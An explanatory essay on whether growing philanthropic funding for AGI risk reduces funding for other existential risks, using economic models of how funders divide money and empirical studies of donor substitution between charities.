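# Does Attention to AGI Risk Reduce Funding for Other Existential Risks?

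## What it means for one risk to take money from another

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a loss so drastic that humanity never recovers its potential. Foundations, private donors and governments fund work to reduce such risks. One of these risks comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Funding for work on AGI risk has grown very fast since 2024, and some people who work on the other risks say this growth has reduced their own funding.

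The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how people could eat after a nuclear war or another blow to world agriculture. In 2025 it halved its programmes and its team, which ALLFED (2025) blamed on funders moving most of their effort to AI. But Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, also spent more on pandemics that year, raising its biosecurity grants from $30 million to $65 million (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

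Both can be right, because ALLFED lost money from a different funder, for a different kind of work, and a foundation with more to give can increase its funding for both AI and biosecurity. Whether ALLFED lost that money to AI depends on where the money would have gone if AI had stayed a minor cause, which nobody can observe.

### The risks and who pays for them

AGI risk here means the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe. Engineered pandemics are outbreaks of pathogens that someone has altered or built. Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity* mentions both viruses engineered with AI tools and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Nuclear war would kill people directly, and smoke from burning cities could then dim the sun and ruin harvests for years (a nuclear winter). The food supply could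 also collapse after a crop disease or a long loss of electricity and industry. Asteroids and very large volcanic eruptions are the natural hazards in the group, and much of their harm would also come from darkness and failed crops.

Not all of these risks could plausibly kill everyone, so most funders work with a wider category, global catastrophic risk, which covers severe global harm whether or not it threatens extinction. The categories overlap because a civilisation that collapses may not recover. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a rough estimate of this effect in the discussion under Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024). (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the source of much of this money.) For risks such as nuclear war, Ord had assumed that a collapse was something like ten times as likely as outright extinction,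 with a 90 per cent chance of recovery. On those numbers, extinction and unrecovered collapse add about equally to existential risk.

The funders differ enormously in size. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the largest share of the couple's giving so far has gone to global health.

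The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for years ALLFED's main supporter, is much smaller. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million of recommended grants. All the money comes from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, so the fund pools the judgement of its twelve evaluators rather than donors' money. Funds that pool many people's money can work on a smaller scale still. One in the *AI safety funder bulletin* makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000. Individual donors rank below these funds in scale. ALLFED's appeal to small donors in late 2025 offered a matching pool of $20,000.

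Governments outspend all of these on pandemics and on tracking asteroids, though perhaps not on AI safety. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes the American, British and European bodies that test AI models as small teams. Todd guessed in 2024 that nuclear security was getting perhaps $30 million of philanthropic money in total.

The AI companies are now creating new funders. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged to give away $1 billion within a year (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a further $40 billion a year that depends on the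 two listings. The last two claims are forecasts, and nobody yet knows how much of the money will go to existential risk of any kind.

### Displacement, and why shares mislead

Displacement occurs when one risk receives less money than it would have if the money or attention for another, here AGI, had not arrived. A field can therefore receive more money every year and still suffer displacement, if it would otherwise have received even more.

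The displacement rate puts a number on this. Write A₁ and O₁ for the money that AGI risk and the other risks actually receive, and A₀ and O₀ for what each would have received in the counterfactual. Then:

displacement rate = (O₀ − O₁) / (A₁ − A₀)

The rate at which AGI risk takes money from other risks is the number of dollars they lose for each dollar added to AGI risk. At a rate of 1, every new dollar for AGI risk comes out of work on some other risk. At 0, the other risks lose nothing. A negative rate means that they gain money, which is called crowding in. For example, donors might start giving because of AI and then fund pandemic work too.

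A risk's share of total funding is a poor measure of whether it has lost money to another risk, though anyone with a grant database can calculate it. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year, half on AGI and half on other risks. A few years later they spend $300 million a year, with 25 per cent going to the other risks. The other risks' share has halved, but their funding has risen from $50 million to $75 million. When their share halves, their funding stays the same if the total doubles and rises if the total more than doubles.

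The extra $25 million doesn't acquit AGI of displacement, though. Suppose that AGI money would have stayed at $50 million without the boom, so that the boom added $175 million. The same observed figures then fit any of these rates:

| Other risks' money without the AGI boom | Effect of the boom on other risks | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | gain of $25 million | −0.14 |
| $75 million | none | 0 |
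| $100 million | loss of $25 million | 0.14 |
| $250 million | loss of $175 million | 1 |

In the last row, donors would have tripled their giving regardless, and AGI work took $175 million that would have gone elsewhere. We cannot distinguish this case from the one in the first row by looking at grant totals.

ALLFED's complaint is at least about an amount of money, because its budget shrank. It also shows that a displacement rate close to zero can hide the near-ruin of a small field. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) sought $800,000 to avoid the cuts. Coefficient Giving alone added $183 million to its AI safety grants that year. The $800,000 is less than half a cent for each dollar of the $183 million, though this comparison only shows scale, since the cut came from another funder. So the share of its own budget that a field has lost matters as well as the displacement rate.

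Grouping the "other risks" together is also a problem because biosecurity can gain funding while food resilience loses it. Even biosecurity's gain is debatable. ALLFED lists "AI-driven biorisk" with AI safety and AI policy among the areas that funders have moved towards. AI-intersection funding is money that a funder gives to biosecurity or nuclear work only where the work concerns AI. An analyst who counts this money as biosecurity funding will find that biosecurity is thriving, but may find the opposite if they count it as AI funding.

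### Four routes

One risk takes money from another most directly when a single funder shifts its budget between them. SFF's procedure makes this competition unusually explicit. For every application, each evaluator enters a curve showing how much good additional dollars would do. Tallinn enters curves for how much he wants to defer to each evaluator, and software then simulates many possible divisions of the money. A food charity therefore competes with every AI laboratory on the list. ALLFED received $30,000 in the 2025 round, all on the recommendation of one of the three panels. But the total was not fixed, and SFF gave far more than the $10 million to $20 million it had expected, so it's hard to say that any particular AI grant took money from ALLFED.

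A funder may be short of staff time rather than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth, and in a recruitment notice it called its catastrophic-risk teams "acutely capacity-constrained" (Coefficient Giving, 2026). A grantmaker who spends a month on AI proposals has a month less for proposals on volcanoes, however much money is available. The same point came up about nuclear security in the discussion under Todd's post. When a large foundation makes small grants in a field it doesn't already cover, they use up time that could go into much bigger grants elsewhere. These shifts can reverse. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, at an estimated $2 million to $4 million each, with the stated aim of funding a wider range of causes.

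Displacement can also occur without any foundation changing its policy, when donors choose between appeals. Donors use matching offers to influence this choice. The donors behind ALLFED's match promised money that "would otherwise support other causes", so each matched dollar moved from another cause to food resilience. Most of SFF's money goes to AI work, and about $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations were matching pledges, which recipients collect only if outsiders also give. These pledges displace funding if the outsiders would otherwise have supported nuclear security, but they bring new money into the field if the outsiders would otherwise have spent it on themselves.

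Concern about AI could also affect funding for other risks indirectly, through public and political attention, though it is less clear whether it would reduce or increase that funding. Voters and ministers may be able to worry about only so many things at once, in which case headlines about AI would displace headlines about nuclear weapons. Or AI may draw in people who would never otherwise have thought about catastrophic risks. Todd's contacts told him in 2024 that AI safety drew more people in than effective altruism did as a topic. ALLFED's appeals try to turn interest in AI into funding for its work on food by arguing that AI makes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and attacks on infrastructure more likely.

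One risk can also take people from another. Todd attributed the growth of AI safety partly to newcomers and partly to people and organisations switching fields, such as Rethink Priorities, a research group that started an AI policy think tank. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a breakdown of that year's grants, likewise mentions many earlier grantees that had pivoted to AI in the last year or two. When a whole organisation pivots, grant records show money leaving its old field even though the funder is still paying the same staff. Conversely, a nuclear programme can lose its best analyst but keep its budget, so funding figures won't show the loss.

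### What a study has to show

To establish displacement, a study has to estimate O₀, the money that other risks would have received without the AGI boom, using something the boom did not alter. A before-and-after comparison isn't enough. One option is to compare fields that depended on AI-minded funders with similar fields that did not. Another is to find a sudden windfall for AI work that was unrelated to the state of the other fields, and see how their funding changed afterwards.

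Testimony about a particular decision is better evidence than a trend line because it bears directly on what the funder would have done without the attention to AI. Denkenberger, for example, wrote that SFF's support fell "due to a shift in SFF's strategic priorities toward AI safety". But this is the recipient's account of the funder's reasons, and the evaluators might have cut the grant anyway. Such testimony is also skewed toward losses, because charities that lose money write emergency appeals, while those that gained from the AI boom have no reason to.

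The usual confounders are other things that change one or both kinds of funding at about the same time. Wealth is probably the most important. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI. If so, AI progress that raises valuations gives them more to spend on every cause and also makes them more worried about AGI. Biosecurity grants would then rise alongside AI grants without either causing the other, and a researcher who looked only at the two trends might report crowding in when AI funding had actually displaced some biosecurity funding.

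Unrelated shocks can mislead in the other direction. ALLFED says that some funders were busy with the gap in global health left by the US Agency for International Development. A few years earlier, the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX had removed a major source of effective-altruist money, and Todd found in 2024 that donors had less to give than before. A fall in nuclear or food grants after that has at least one possible cause other than AI. A programme may also lose its grant only because it has finished or disappointed.

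Funders also react to one another. When a new donor pays for something an existing funder would have covered, the existing funder can spend its money elsewhere, which people in this field call "funging" (from "fungible"). Money lost from one funder may therefore be partly replaced by another. While SFF's support was shrinking, ALLFED began a US policy project with money from Longview, another philanthropic group. Measuring how much a field has lost requires adding up its funding from all sources.

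Even the totals depend on how an analyst sorts and dates the grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* gives a best guess of $161,000 for catastrophic risks other than AI and biology, with a range of $30,000 to $292,000 depending on how one classifies organisations with more than one line of work. Coefficient Giving's recent $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers three years. An analyst who counts it all in the first year will record a surge and then a drop that Epoch would not experience.

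## Economic theory of how funders divide their money

Any estimate of what the other risks would have received without the AGI boom depends on a theory of how funders divide their money. Economists have several such theories, most of them developed for ordinary charity and government grants. Applied to existential risk, these theories imply displacement rates from 1 to well below zero.

### One funder with one budget

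Take a foundation that has B dollars to divide among several risks. It gives each risk a weight w, which covers both how bad the risk is and how much money can do about it. Assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of a risk's funding does the same amount of good. The foundation then looks for the grants x₁, x₂ and so on that add up to B and make this sum as large as possible:

w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + …

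The next dollar for a risk does w/x of good. If that figure were higher for pandemics than for AI, the foundation could do better by moving a dollar from AI to pandemics. At the best division the figure is therefore the same for every risk, which means that:

grant to a risk = B × (its weight / sum of all weights)

Suppose a foundation has a budget of $90 million and gives equal weight to three risks: AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The foundation then decides that AI matters three times as much as it had thought.

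| Budget | Weight on AI | AI | Each of the other two | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 30 | 30 | (starting point) |
| 90 | 3 | 54 | 18 | 1 |
| 150 | 3 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| 200 | 3 | 120 | 40 | −0.22 |

Tripling AI's weight cuts the other risks' combined share from 67 to 40 per cent whatever the budget, but the amount they receive depends on how much the budget grows. They receive the same amount as before if it grows in proportion to the sum of the weights, which here rises from 3 to 5. In the last row they gain 20 between them while AI gains 90, so the rate is −20/90, or −0.22.

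These rates assume that the budget grew because of concern about AI. If the foundation would have had 150 anyway, each risk would have received 50 without that concern. AI now gets 40 more and the other two lose 20 each, so the displacement rate is 1. The rate is also 1 if the budget would have been 200 anyway. So inside a single foundation, the amount of displacement depends on why the budget grew. Money from rising AI valuations, for instance, would have arrived even if the donors had never started to worry about AGI.

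The logarithm is used for convenience, and other curves give different amounts. If returns fall off faster, so that the next dollar does w/x² of good, tripling the weight on AI only raises its grant from 30 to about 42. The displacement rate is still 1, because the budget is fixed and the extra 12 must come from the other causes.

Real foundations close programmes, which logarithmic returns rule out because they make the first dollar to any field infinitely valuable. One reason for closing a programme is that other funders may already be paying for the best work in the field. Suppose each of the three risks gets 20 from elsewhere, so that the foundation's next dollar does w/(x + 20) of good. Tripling the weight on AI now leaves the other risks with 10 each from the foundation rather than 18, and at six times the original weight they get nothing from it. A modest change of view at a foundation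 can therefore end a small programme if the foundation thinks others already fund the basics.

### Funders who care only about the total

In that last example, the foundation takes account of other people's money. Economists study this behaviour using the concept of *public goods*, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid. A lower chance of nuclear war is one of the purest examples. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that when private donors pay for a public good, moving income from one donor to another leaves the total gift unchanged, even if one of them is much keener on the cause.

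Warr assumed that donors divide their income between private spending and a single public good, that they take one another's gifts as fixed, and that they care about the total but not about who paid. Suppose Anna and Ben each have an income of 90 and care equally about private spending and the total gift, again with logarithmic returns. Each gives until their own private spending equals the total gift. Both keep 60 and give 30, so the total gift is 60. If 20 of Anna's income goes to Ben instead, Anna cuts her gift to 10, Ben raises his to 50, and the total is still 60.

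In the proof, how much donors spend on themselves depends only on prices and the total gift. Adding all the donors' budgets together then shows that the total gift depends only on their combined income, not on how that income is divided among them.

If you move 40 from Anna to Ben, the result fails because Anna would have to give minus 10 to keep her private spending at 60. She stops giving, Ben gives half of his 130, and the total rises to 65. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) generalised Warr's result in *On the private provision of public goods* and identified this limit. Small transfers among people who already give change nothing, while larger ones change who gives and therefore the total. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) restate the same two conditions in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*: the transfer involves only contributors, and nobody loses as much as they were giving.

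By the same logic, one funder's gift leads others to give less. If an outside foundation gives 30 to Anna and Ben's cause, they each cut their own gift from 30 to 20. The cause then receives 70 instead of 60, a net gain of only 10. If a government instead raises the 30 by taxing Anna and Ben, their gifts fall by a total of 30 and the cause gains nothing.

Anna and Ben spend what they withdraw on themselves. A foundation is more likely to move it to another risk, which can make displacement negative, so that new money for one risk increases funding for the others. Suppose the earlier foundation, with 90 to divide among three equally weighted risks, cares about the total in each field. A new donor arrives with 30 for AI. Together they have 120, and the foundation wants 40 in each field, so it cuts its own AI grants from 30 to 10 and raises pandemics and nuclear war to 40 each. The new donor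 meant to fund only AI, but 20 of the 30 has in effect gone to the other two risks. The displacement rate is −2, since the others gain 20 while AI gains 10.

Once the newcomer gives 45, the foundation has no AI funding left to withdraw, so any further money given to AI stays there. Likewise, a new donor to nuclear security would free some of the foundation's money for AI.

This example assumes that the foundation's view of AI hasn't changed. If its weight on AI triples when the newcomer arrives, the newcomer has to contribute 60 to keep the other risks at 30 each. This matches the table's row for a budget of 150, because funders who have the same weights and care only about totals act like one foundation with a pooled budget, as long as none of them has run out of grants to withdraw.

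Funders of work on existential risks differ in how much weight they give each cause. Warr warned that his proof does not extend directly to two or more public goods, because adding up the budgets then leaves more equations than unknowns. Faias and colleagues describe a later result by Cornes and Itaya showing that his conclusion still holds in some cases, depending on whether a donor gives to both causes. Suppose one donor gives only to AI, another only to biosecurity, and a third to both. If income moves from the AI donor to the biosecurity donor, the AI donor gives less, the biosecurity donor gives more, and the third donor shifts money from biosecurity to AI until both totals are back where they started.

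Coefficient Giving funds both AI and biosecurity, so it can move money from one to the other. A field that none of the AI funders supports gets none of the money they withdraw from AI.

Donations can also fall because charities do less fundraising. Hagen (2024), in *Strategic interaction in the market for charitable donations*, describes a model by Andreoni and Payne in which government grants have this effect. AI safety groups with large foundation grants might likewise stop seeking small donors, which would leave those donors more open to appeals from other fields, but it is not known whether the groups do this.

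Economists have long had doubts about the assumption that donors care only about the total amount given. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, argued that it has "untenable implications". Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that under this assumption the fraction of people who give would shrink towards zero as the economy grows, because people would leave the giving to others. But most American households give something.

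That objection is weaker for existential risk. The field depends on a handful of large funders whose staff know roughly what the others pay for and openly discuss how one grant frees up money for another. They probably resemble Warr's donors more than the average household does. But they don't know one another's plans exactly, and some have reasons to want to make a grant themselves.

### Warm glow

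Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, built those reasons into the theory. His donors care about the total, but they also get a "warm glow" from giving, which may come from sympathy, guilt or social pressure. Someone else's dollar is therefore not a perfect substitute for their own, and Andreoni concluded that crowding out would be incomplete.

If Anna and Ben shift half of the weight they put on the total to the size of their own gifts, they give about 39 each. When the outside foundation then gives its 30, they cut their gifts by a little over 2 each, so about 85 per cent of the new money is a net gain for the cause, compared with a third without the warm glow.

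A foundation can feel something like warm glow, since it can want credit for a field it helped to build and its staff can be attached to their grantees. This can either help or hurt funding for the other risks. A nuclear funder that values its own role will stay when a new nuclear donor arrives, which protects the field. But an AI funder that values its role will also stay in AI when new AI donors arrive, instead of moving money to pandemics and nuclear war. With strong warm glow, the displacement rate of −2 in the newcomer example moves towards zero.

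### Whether generosity has a limit

Warm-glow theory doesn't settle whether donors who give to AI safety will give less to other causes. A donor who gets the warm glow from having given at all this year may feel that a gift to AI safety is enough, but one who gets it from supporting a particular cause has no reason to drop that cause because of AI.

In *The Altruism Budget*, Gee and Meer (2019) ask whether the amount donors are willing to give is fixed. If it is, every dollar that a new cause attracts comes out of another gift, but if it can grow, a cause that moves people may lead them to spend less on themselves instead. The Ice Bucket Challenge of 2014 coincided with a rise of over 200 per cent in donations to the ALS Association, which works on motor neurone disease. Total US giving stayed at about 2 per cent of GDP between 2012 and 2017, which fits either view because one charity is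 far too small to move the national figure. Gee and Meer call the research as a whole "decidedly mixed".

Displacement between existential risks can be low even if the altruism budget is nearly fixed. A donor who starts giving $10 a year to AI safety might take $4 from her savings, $5 from her gifts to global health and $1 from a nuclear charity. Her other causes then lose 60 cents for each dollar she gives to AI safety, but the displacement rate between existential risks is only 0.1. Global health has had the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving, so their foundation could fund a lot of AI safety work by giving less to global health.

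A budget may also be fixed over a longer period than a year. Gee and Meer point out that a gift today could reduce what a donor gives next year or leaves in a will, so data from a single year would make the donor's giving look more flexible than it is. Foundations' budgets may instead be less flexible within a grant round than over several years. Even within a round, a budget can grow, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's did in 2025.

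### How other risks could gain

The simplest way to get a negative rate is through new donors. Suppose worry about AI leads someone to donate money they would otherwise have spent on a bigger house. If they give 90 to AI and 10 to pandemics, the rate is about −0.11.

These newcomers needn't disturb existing donors in other fields either. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, models people who each have a favourite cause and give only to that one. Suppose a government taxes such a donor a little and spends the money on a different cause. In Chung's simplest example, the donor's own gift doesn't change at all and the tax comes out of private spending. (If people feel each further cut in private spending more sharply, the gift does fall, but by less than a dollar for each dollar of tax.)

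If the two causes are complements, meaning that progress on one makes the other more worthwhile, the donor gives more than before, an effect called crowding in. Chung thinks that many charitable causes are complements, but he bases this on introspection and leaves testing it to others.

Efforts to reduce different existential risks are complements in one way, because preventing a nuclear war is worth less if AI is going to destroy civilisation anyway. Suppose the two risks are independent and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30 per cent. If AI safety work cuts it to 10 per cent, the chance that there will be a future for nuclear work to protect rises from 70 to 90 per cent. That makes nuclear work about 29 per cent more valuable, so this argument predicts that success in AI safety will crowd in funding for it. But a donor whose estimate of the AI risk rises from 10 to 30 per cent will value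 nuclear work about 22 per cent less, so the argument also predicts that growing alarm about AI will displace that funding.

Concern about AI could also draw attention to another risk, as when people worry that AI will help someone design a pathogen. In the one-foundation example, if the weight on AI triples and the weight on pandemics doubles while the budget stays at 90, AI gets 45, pandemics still get 30, and nuclear war drops to 15. The displacement rate is 1, but someone who looked only at biosecurity would see no displacement, because all the displaced money comes from nuclear war.

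A fund that covers several risks can use donors' interest in AI to support work on the others. Chung considers an organiser who raises money for many conflict zones, only two of which potential donors know well from the news. If she raises money for each zone separately, people give only to those two. If she pools the donations, she can send money wherever a crisis breaks out, but giving appeals less to donors who mainly care about one zone. A general fund for global catastrophic risks faces the same trade-off. It can attract donors with AI and spend some of their money on volcanic risk, but if it spends too much on that, they may leave for a fund that supports only AI work.

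A grant can also signal a group's quality to other donors. The economist Heutel found that government grants attracted private donations, which is consistent with a signalling model. Large foundations sometimes seek this effect. *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) gives the example of the Gates Foundation, which encouraged Rotary groups worldwide to raise money to fight polio. An AI funder who vouches for a biosecurity group could attract other donors to it in the same way. However, those donors might only be switching from another biosecurity group, in which case the field gains no money.

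### Why money may stay where it is

In the models above, funders can move money freely, but in practice much of it is already committed. A three-year nuclear grant runs for three years even if its funder's views on AI change, so displacement may only show up when the grant comes up for renewal. Money in an endowment restricted to one purpose may never move to another.

A donor can also restrict a new gift to AI, but other funders can offset it by moving their own money elsewhere, as the foundation did in the newcomer example when every dollar of the 30 went to AI. A restricted gift raises AI's total by its full amount only if the other funders can't or won't withdraw money.

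Staff expertise also slows the movement of money between causes. A biosecurity specialist can't immediately start judging AI research, and while she stays in her job her programme will probably keep making grants. Over a few years, however, the need for expertise can increase displacement. At a foundation short of staff time, such as Coefficient Giving, the limit is working weeks rather than dollars, so each week spent on AI can displace nearly a week of work on other risks, even when there is money to spare.

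A field can absorb only so much money at a time, because a limited number of organisations can use a grant well and starting more takes time. If AI groups can use no more than 40, a foundation with a budget of 90 and a tripled weight on AI gives AI 40 instead of 54, and the other risks get 25 each instead of 18. The displacement rate is still 1, but less money has moved. If the budget then grows to 150 while AI groups can still use only 40, the other risks get 55 each, unless the foundation prefers to save the money until AI groups can use it. As AI groups become able to use more money, less is left over for the other risks, which may then lose funding they did not lose at first.

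The other fields can also use only so much money at a time, and a cut can lower that limit. A food-resilience group that lays off half its researchers can't simply use double the money two years later, because those people will have found other jobs. A temporary shift towards AI could therefore leave a lasting gap, even if the foundation returns to its original weights.

Andreoni and Payne observe that charities are vulnerable when they rely on a few major donors. In a field with hundreds of donors, different donors will follow different models, and the losses may partly cancel out, but in a field with one main funder, the outcome depends on what that funder does.

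### What each model would look like in the records

| Model | Displacement rate | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| One funder, fixed budget | 1 | The funder's other grants fall as its AI grants rise, and its total stays the same |
| One funder, budget grows because of AI | Below 1, perhaps negative | AI's share rises, while grants for other risks may fall, hold steady or grow |
| Funders care only about totals, new AI donor arrives | Negative, until existing funders have left AI | Existing funders cut their AI grants and spend more on other risks |
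| Funders have strong warm glow, new AI donor arrives | Near 0 | Existing funders hardly change their grants |
| Fixed altruism budget | Between 0 and 1 | People who start giving to AI cut other gifts, perhaps to causes outside existential risk |
| Expandable altruism budget | From just under 1 to below 0 | The same people give more in total, and their other gifts may hold up |
| Restricted grants and scarce expertise | Near 0 at first | Little changes until grants end or staff leave |

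Some of these patterns are hard to tell apart. When a foundation's AI and biosecurity grants both rise, as Coefficient Giving's did in 2025, the increase fits the second row, but it also fits a displacement rate of 1 if the budget would have grown anyway. An unchanged nuclear budget might mean that nuclear funders are strongly motivated by warm glow, or only that they are halfway through a three-year grant.

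The arrival of a large new AI donor is more informative, because the models predict different responses from existing funders. If existing funders care only about the total funding for each risk and haven't changed their view of AI, their own AI grants should fall and their other grants should rise. If their AI grants stay level, they are probably attached to their own role in the field. If they raise their AI grants and cut the rest, they have changed their minds about how much AI matters, which would be the most worrying result for the other risks.

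## What studies of charitable giving show about competing causes

Economists have tested these theories mainly on ordinary donors. They typically look for something that makes people give more to one charity, such as an earthquake or a matching offer, and check whether those people's other gifts fall. Simply comparing donors with one another could mislead, because generous people tend to give more to everything. Gifts to different causes would seem to go together even if each extra gift reduced the donor's giving to another cause.

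The displacement rate works for ordinary charities too, with the favoured charity in the place of AGI risk.

### Experiments in the laboratory

In most laboratory experiments on giving, participants receive money to divide between themselves and real charities. The experimenter then makes one charity cheaper to support, for instance by adding to each gift, and measures how gifts to the others change. *Substitution Between (and Motivations for) Charitable Contributions* (Reinstein, 2007) found that when participants gave a dollar more to one charity, their gifts to the others fell by a total of 37 cents. The drop was 80 cents when participants kept giving something to both charities.

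The lower figure includes people who gave nothing to the other charity and so had nothing to withdraw. Similarly, a donor who becomes interested in AI risk can't cut her funding for nuclear work if she never provided any, but a foundation that funds both can.

Reinstein's participants also switched more readily between charities with similar purposes, such as UNICEF and CARE. In *Demand for Giving to Multiple Charities*, Filiz-Ozbay and Uler (2019) predict this pattern for charities that offer rebates, which return part of each gift to the donor. In their model, a charity that raises its rebate draws donations away from a substitute (they call this "stealing") but not from a charity whose work complements its own.

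In *Is Charitable Giving a Zero-Sum Game?*, Schmitz (2021) used a dictator game, in which one person alone decides how much of a sum to give away. Schmitz varied which similar charities participants could choose from, and sometimes offered to match gifts to one charity picked at random. Participants shifted their giving only slightly from one charity to another.

Deryugina and Marx (2020) survey earlier research in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* and list both of these experiments among the many in which an incentive or opportunity to give to one charity reduced gifts to others. But they doubt that giving in a laboratory resembles ordinary giving. A participant sees the charities side by side, decides in one sitting, and spends money the experimenter has just handed over. At home, the same person would rarely compare charities so directly and could make up for a skipped gift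 next month.

### Experiments on real donors

DonorsChoose is an American website where teachers ask the public to fund classroom materials. Some requests qualify for matching money, based only on features visible on the page. Meer (2017), in *Does fundraising create new giving?*, could therefore separate the effect of the match from the appeal of the request. Matches raised gifts to the requests that qualified without reducing gifts to similar requests, either at the time or later. This is surprising if similar causes compete most for donations, because few causes are more alike than two classroom requests.

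In contrast, an earlier study of the same website by Meer found that each request was less likely to be funded when more requests competed for donors. Both results can hold because a match gives donors a reason to give more, while a longer list of requests only gives them more to choose from. The AI boom has done some of each, bringing new money but also new organisations that apply to the same funders as everyone else.

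In *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?* (2025), Adena and Hager randomly assigned almost 8,000 postal codes across Germany to receive either Save the Children's fundraising videos on Facebook or none. Instead of relying on clicks, they counted donations from each postal code to Save the Children and other charities. The videos raised donations to Save the Children during the campaign and for five weeks afterwards. Some of the increase came at the expense of similar charities.

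The design is strong because the areas that saw the videos were chosen at random. A charity's own records can't show whether its fundraising reduced giving to other causes, since Save the Children would have seen only its own gain.

### Disaster appeals and gifts that move in time

It is easy to mistake a gift made at a different time for a lost one. Suppose a donor normally gives a nuclear charity £100 in spring and £100 in autumn. If she gives £110 in spring and £90 in autumn after an earthquake appeal, she has given £10 earlier than usual, and the charity loses nothing over the year. If she gives £100 in spring and £90 in autumn, the charity loses £10. Her autumn gift is £90 in both cases, so a researcher needs the spring figure to tell them apart.

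Telling these apart requires frequent records of gifts to many charities over a long period. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses such records from the Charities Aid Foundation, which runs accounts that British donors use only for giving. The data cover 107,559 people and 4.5 million gifts to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014.

During those years the Disasters Emergency Committee, an umbrella body for thirteen large aid charities, launched six national appeals. The researchers compared daily donations in the 20 weeks after each appeal with those at other times, adjusting for trends, season, holidays and day of the week. The percentages below come from their estimates.

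| Weeks after the appeal began | The thirteen aid charities | All other charities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 381% above normal | 10% above normal |
| 5 to 9 | about 54% above normal | below normal |
| 10 to 14 | about 12% above normal | returning to normal |
| 15 to 19 | normal | normal |
| Whole 20 weeks | about 71% above normal | no clear change |

Donations to other charities rose in the first five weeks, then fell over the next five, cancelling the gain. Taken alone, the first period would look like crowding in and the second like displacement. Total donations over the whole period were almost 7 per cent higher than normal.

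This result is strong evidence against full displacement, but it doesn't rule out partial displacement. If every extra pound for disaster relief had come from other charities, their income would have dropped by 4.5 per cent, and the data clearly reject a drop that large. The estimated change was a fall of 0.8 per cent, which Scharf and colleagues treat as zero. Taken at face value, that fall implies a displacement rate of a little under 0.2.

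Donations to health charities, however, were 5 per cent lower over the 20 weeks. Health isn't the obvious rival to overseas disaster relief, and other international charities received more in the first few weeks. The total for "other charities" therefore didn't show the loss in one field, and a total for all the other existential risks might miss a similar loss.

The early rise in other gifts came entirely from the roughly 62 per cent of the sample who also gave to a disaster appeal at some point. If the appeals had reminded everyone of charity in general, the rest should have given more too. Among donors who gave to both kinds of charity within the five weeks after an appeal, 42 per cent did so on the same day, compared with 52 per cent at other times, so they were not simply making all their gifts at once. In a 2022 interview, the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and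 the Lift/Shift Question*, Smith was more sympathetic to the reminder explanation, suggesting that thinking about disaster relief prompts people to remember their other charities. This is consistent with the findings if appeals remind only the people they have already moved.

The researchers ran the same test on Britain's two big charity telethons, following donations for ten weeks. Each telethon raises £50 million to £100 million in a night. Other charities again gained donations, and this time they kept the gain.

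Scharf and colleagues conclude that donors see charities as substitutes for one another, although these results might suggest otherwise. In their model, an appeal makes people want to give more overall and also makes them prefer the charity making the appeal. Other charities lose only when the second effect outweighs the first. They argue that the pattern of early gains and later falls could only arise if donors substitute between the two kinds of gift, and that the rise in total giving hid this. If a donor's total giving could not rise, giving more to the charity making the appeal would mean giving less to others.

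### Tornadoes and tax returns

Deryugina and Marx used tornadoes to study the same question across the United States. A tornado strikes with little warning and damages a narrow strip of land, so people elsewhere in the state hear about it without suffering from it. The researchers matched 327 deadly tornadoes between 2002 and 2017 with the charitable deductions that people in almost 27,000 ZIP codes claimed on their tax returns. They measured each tornado's severity by its death toll.

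Each additional death raised donations by about $2.2 million among people who lived in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path. The standard error was $1.1 million, so the true figure could be from just above zero to about $4.3 million. The data cover only households that itemise their deductions, which make up about 30 per cent of households but give about 84 per cent of the money that individuals donate. The result is therefore a better guide to total giving by individuals than to how a typical household gives.

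Because total giving rose, the displacement rate must be below 1, but it could still be well above 0. If people gave $3 million to victims and withheld $0.8 million from other charities, the tax returns would show the same $2.2 million increase as if they had given $2.2 million and withheld nothing.

Charities' own filings show that those within 20 miles of a tornado received about $740,000 more for each death. Charities elsewhere in the state, near the people who had increased their giving, didn't receive less. In an earlier version of the paper, from May 2020, Deryugina and Marx calculated that the data ruled out displacement rates above 0.16.

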